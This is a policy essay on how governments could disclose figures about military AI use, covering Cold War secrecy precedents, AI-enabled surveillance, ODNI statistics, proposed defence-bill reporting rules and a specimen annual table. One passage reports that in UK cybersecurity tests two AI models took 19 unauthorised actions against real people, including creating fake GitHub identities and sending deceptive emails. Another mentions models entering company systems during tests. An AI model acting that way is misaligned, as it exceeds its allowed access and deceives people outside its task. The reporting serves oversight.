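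A rival can also correctly infer secret work from a lack of publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched scientific journals for new work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, and found that scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on it for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

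Physicists had withheld the papers to keep useful data from an enemy, and the papers' absence gave Flyorov his clue. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes a 1939 attempt to stop publication by voluntary agreement, which failed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join. In April 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published.

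Flyorov's letter was only part of what moved Stalin to act. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flyorov also lectured to other physicists at a time when Soviet nuclear research had stalled. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, urging from scientists and reports from spies led Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

Flyorov could not tell from the missing papers how large each project was. The Americans were about to build an industry for making bombs, while Germany never came close to having one, yet their journals looked the same to him. Inferring a secret project from missing papers would be harder with AI today. Companies keep releasing models to the public while they supply the military, so foreign observers may see no sudden gap in the literature.

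Even governments with spies can misjudge their rivals. The officials who overestimated the Soviet force had the best secret information available in the United States. Secret estimates also leak, and politicians attacked President Eisenhower with leaked estimates that the public could not check. Independent public figures would not have replaced intelligence, but they could have made the wildest claims harder to sustain.

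The harder objection is that a government may benefit from being misjudged. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles lasted for years, and the Americans saw through it only as the Berlin crisis neared its peak. An army that has been slow to adopt AI has a similar reason to hide the fact, and doing so may be rational. But this secrecy can lead to an arms race that neither side needed, and the country that kept the secret also has to pay for its share.

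### Power over citizens

Watching a whole population used to take many people. Suppose a government wants to read 10 million private messages a day and one analyst can read 500. It needs 20,000 analysts. If a language model reads every message first and passes on one in a thousand, the government needs only 20 analysts.

A programme of the first kind would be hard to hide, because its 20,000 employees would show up in budgets and buildings. The second kind could fit into an existing office. Outsiders who judge a government's reach by the size of its security services would see no change while the number of people under surveillance rose a thousandfold.

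There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used a frontier model for mass surveillance of Americans, though Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to risk its business. The clearest reports of similar use describe Israeli language models that flagged angry Palestinians, but those reports concern people under military occupation rather than a government's own citizens.

Judges, inspectors general and congressional committees, some of whose members may see classified records, are real safeguards, and most countries have weaker ones. But a committee can investigate only what it hears about, and agencies do not always volunteer bad news. Oversight has therefore often depended on employees who refuse an order, complain to an inspector or go to the press.

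AI could also reduce the number of people who would report an unlawful programme. If one employee in a thousand would do so, a staff of 20,000 would include about 20 such people, while a staff of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including one. As fewer people know about a programme, the absence of complaints becomes weaker evidence that the government is obeying the law.

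## What could be disclosed without exposing operations

Governments could answer many of the open questions about military AI without describing any operations. How much they can safely disclose depends on how detailed and how old the figures are, and who receives them.

### The case for secrecy

An adversary usually has to capture or steal a weapon to study it, but anyone can rent a commercial AI model. If the Pentagon published the exact version that its analysts use to read captured documents, an adversary could subscribe to the same model and try forged documents on it until one fooled it. Published test results would save the adversary much of that work. Toh and Ayoub mention a September 2025 Army memo that detailed "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that uses AI. An opposing army would want to read such a memo before the Army fixed the faults.

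Recent usage figures could reveal plans. A sudden rise in Persian translation at one headquarters might be the first sign of an attack on Iran. Figures that look harmless individually can also give away a secret when combined, much as Armen Alchian worked out the hydrogen bomb's fuel from share prices.

Disclosure could also speed up an arms race. If the Pentagon reported that AI had halved its planning time, Chinese officers could cite the figure to demand more money for their own systems. If it reported that few units used AI, a rival might decide to act before more of them adopted it. China would not have to publish anything in return. Secrecy can speed up an arms race too, as it did during the missile gap, when Soviet secrecy encouraged the Americans to build more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

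These arguments justify withholding model versions, test failures and recent figures for single commands. They are much weaker reasons to withhold old, broad totals. Suppose 2,000 planners preparing an operation each send 20 extra prompts a day for ten working days, which adds 400,000 prompts. At a headquarters that normally sends a million prompts a month, an adversary would see a 40% jump. In a yearly total of 500 million for the whole department, the same prompts would add 0.08%, and the total would probably be published long after the operation.

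### Surveillance statistics

American intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures about some of their most secret work. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is the thirteenth in a series that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began in June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance. Its best-known figure concerns Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person.

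The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives a figure of 129,080 from an earlier edition of the annual report, apparently for 2017. The public can therefore see that the number has nearly tripled without learning who the targets are.

The figures about Americans have had more political effect. In 2022 the government disclosed that the FBI had searched Section 702 data for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in a year, and the number featured heavily in Congress's debate over renewing the law. In 2025 the FBI used 7,413 search terms to look for information about Americans. ODNI attributes much of the lower level in recent years to tighter technical and policy controls, although the FBI has also changed how it counts.

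A total can mislead without an explanation. In 2025, the NSA disclosed the names of 24,487 Americans or American organisations to other agencies that asked for them, almost twice as many as in 2024. The increase might look like a surge in domestic spying to readers who didn't know that a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure caused it. The statistical report explains this and sets out in detail how the agencies count. The Pentagon has never set out how it counts GenAI.mil's users.

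Nobody has publicly shown that these statistics helped a target escape. The government might keep such evidence secret, but ODNI publishes more detail than the law requires, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the totals were causing damage.

### Nuclear stockpile totals

In May 2010 the United States announced that its nuclear stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The announcement left out where the warheads were, how many were ready to fire and what they were aimed at. Outside researchers had already estimated the total closely, so rival intelligence services probably learned little from it. There is no public evidence that the release helped an attacker.

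The releases depended on who was in office. The first Trump administration stopped them in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed them in 2021 with a figure of 3,750 warheads. Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile in 2021, when it also raised its warhead limit to 260. The surveillance statistics have been published more consistently, probably because Congress made many of them compulsory from 2015. If the Pentagon published AI figures voluntarily, it could stop once they became embarrassing.

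Warheads are also easier to count than AI use. They are similar enough for a total to be meaningful, whereas a total of prompts could combine requests to correct punctuation with requests for help choosing a target.

### Figures for the public

The most useful public figure would be the share of AI use that goes to each kind of task. An agency could estimate it from a random sample of prompts. If inspectors with clearances drew 1,000 prompts from a classified network and found that 100 concerned intelligence analysis, the true share would very probably be between 8% and 12%. The inspectors could publish the percentages and keep the prompts secret. This would work only if the agency kept its prompts, and many systems erase them.

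Toh and Ayoub want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems, with links to procurement records and an account of how they managed the risks. They would let agencies waive safeguards only for specific and serious security reasons, and for no more than a year. They proposed these measures in March 2026 as improvements to the Biden administration's rules. President Trump rescinded those rules in June, so the proposals would now need a new policy or a law.

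The Pentagon's operational testing office already publishes a yearly unclassified report on weapons, which could serve as a model for disclosing AI test results. Toh and Ayoub want the office to continue this reporting and test more AI, although the department has cut the office's staff and budget. Testers could keep the questions secret and publish only whether each new AI system scored better or worse than the last. Readers would have to trust that the test was good, but they could see whether scores fell.

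A government can report AI failures without publishing instructions for repeating them, as the UK has done. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

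The institute added that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. A military total would need a similar note and would be more sensitive, since it might describe an operation rather than tests like the institute's.

### Reports to Congress and inspectors

Congress is considering whether to make the Pentagon count AI incidents. Section 1501 of the May 2026 text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the department to collect reports of AI incidents and weaknesses in one place. Incidents would include unintended harm, systems operating outside their approved limits, serious losses of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses.

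An official would sort the reports by whether the whole department, one programme or a local unit needed to respond. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the system. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report problems in good faith without punishment, which matters because a low number of reports is reassuring only if people feel safe making them.

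Each year from 2027 to 2031, the defence committees would receive the number of reports in each category and a summary of trends. The yearly report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The text does not require anyone to publish the unclassified part, but a committee could. The programme would cover the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the CIA.

Another provision, Section 1513, would require the Pentagon to update its weapons policy to cover AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. The updated policy would cover much of the targeting advice that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It would also have to set rules on auditability, which could help an investigator find out later whether AI had affected a strike.

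By mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). It is unclear whether either provision will be in the final law.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill, proposed by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, that would require disclosures from contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour once they recognised the problem as material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

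The threshold could be hard to apply because the two official maximum values for OpenAI's 2025 award fall on either side of it, so the company's duties might depend on which figure counted. A developer also can't report a fault that appears only in classified prompts it can't read.

Just Security counted five senators who introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026. Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require the military to keep detailed records of how it selected targets, for later review, and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo. Peter Welch's AWARE Act, which Toh and Ayoub support as a starting point, would require the Pentagon to assess risks every year. Yearly assessments would be easier to produce than targeting records, but only records made at the time could settle a question like the one about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

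One report on future capability is already required. The 2026 defence act created a steering committee on advanced AI, which LawAI lists among the act's main AI provisions. Harper reported that the steering committee must deliver its findings, including an assessment of the resources the Pentagon will need for AI, to the defence committees by 31 January 2027.

Auditors and inspectors general can go further than a written report because they can demand documents and question staff. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to ask GAO to review how the Pentagon protects privacy and civil liberties when it uses AI. GAO could then publish a version without the secrets, as it did with its audit of the 2021 inventory. But intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO audits, and inspectors general keep their jobs only as long as the president tolerates them. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector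 general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

### Government testing and the August 2026 framework

The US government also tests AI models before the public gets them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the center tests the versions that soldiers use. If it does, it could publish how much each version's refusals and errors differ from the commercial model's, which would partly make up for the missing safety documents.

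In August 2026 the White House added a second, more secretive process. President Trump had ordered officials in June to write a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. Nolan wrote that the companies agreed to it, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreement after the meeting.

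The framework concerns the release of models, not their military use, but it is a test of what happens when only officials and a few companies can read the rules. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models it covers. The government may keep a model for up to 30 days, reportedly in a secure setting with detailed access logs. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly determine which models qualify. Open-weight models appear to be exempt.

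Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, because detailed hacking tests could help criminals improve their tools. That reason does not apply to the definitions, the appeal process or the number of models reviewed. Campus Technology points out that customers will not know which tests a model passed or how it compares with another. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary.

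Semafor compared the framework with drug approval and car safety tests, whose methods are public. However, it suggested that the government may have little to hide yet because its methods are so undeveloped. If so, publishing them would be more embarrassing than dangerous. The companies also have business at stake. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that they had pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

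The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for records and received 132 pages in September, but these revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

### Declarations to other states

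Governments have discussed military AI at length but told each other little about their own use. More than 50 countries have endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is not binding and has no provision for countries to report how many systems they have. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final statement. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

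The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to collect countries' views on military AI, which are easier to give than numbers. Governments already report their yearly trade in tanks, warships and other major weapons to an older UN register, and most countries have used it at least once. AI would fit that register badly because an army can download a model, leaving no import for customs officers to record.

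Declarations about AI are hard to check. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can inspect the other's software to confirm that humans do.

Private notice of accidents might be more practical, because both sides would gain from it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent clashes between their ships and aircraft, and their navies kept meeting to discuss dangerous encounters until the end of the Cold War. If an American military model accidentally entered a Chinese government network, as commercial models have entered companies' systems during tests, quickly notifying China could stop it from treating the accident as an attack. The notice would reveal a failure, but China might have detected the break-in anyway.

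### Using AI to classify documents

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that could change how much the Pentagon releases about any subject. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a small-scale trial will start within six months, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make.

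In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for slowing the release of information and eroding public trust. An Air Force notice in August described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. One reviewer spending a minute on each page would need about 1,300 working years to read them.

Faster review could therefore lead to many more releases. But ACME will presumably apply the rules that officials give it. If those rules classify every count of AI users, the software could enforce them more consistently than clerks do, and fewer figures would be released by accident. Much of what the Pentagon withholds is also unclassified. It blacked out contract pages partly to protect corporate secrets, and better classification would not change that.

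Mistakes could spread faster too. If ACME wrongly cleared one page in 1,000, clearing the backlog alone would release 140,000 pages that should have stayed secret. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that an adversary could also piece together a secret from many separate releases. But he agreed that over-classification is a real problem and said most information is not very sensitive.

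A cautious agency might respond to these risks by setting the software to withhold anything doubtful. The pilot's effect on openness will depend heavily on that setting. The Pentagon could reveal how cautious the setting is by publishing how many pages ACME reviewed, how many it recommended for release and how often people overruled it. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

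### A specimen annual table

The table below is an example of what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could jointly publish each year, six months after the year ends. All the numbers are invented.

| Line | Specimen entry | Warning it would restore | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of frontier models | 600,000 on unclassified networks, 40,000 on classified ones | Rivals and the public could judge the pace of adoption without inflated login counts | The overall pace, which a slow adopter may want to hide |
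| Share of prompts on classified networks, by task | Office work 60%, intelligence 25%, planning 10%, cyber 4%, targeting 1% | Growing dependence on AI in important decisions | A change of priorities, if the categories were too narrow |
| Exercises in which staff worked without AI | 14 | Loss of the ability to manage without it | Very little, if the results went only to Congress |
| AI incidents | 3 department-wide, 41 at programme level, 260 local | Failures that never reach the press | A weakness, if the entry described the incident |
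| Safeguard waivers in force | 9 | Systems in use without normal checks | That some systems may be easier to attack |
| AI-assisted searches for information about Americans | 5,200 | Growth in surveillance at home | Almost nothing about any one investigation |
| Dangerous new capabilities reported to a civilian testing body | 2 | Capabilities that the public has not seen | That a discovery exists, which could set rivals looking for it |

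The last line is the riskiest to disclose, because knowing that something is possible can save a rival years of doubt, even without details. Governments sometimes accept that risk, as American agencies did when they warned of the cryptography discoveries. An agency that could not accept the risk could report the number to Congress immediately and publish it once a defence was in place.
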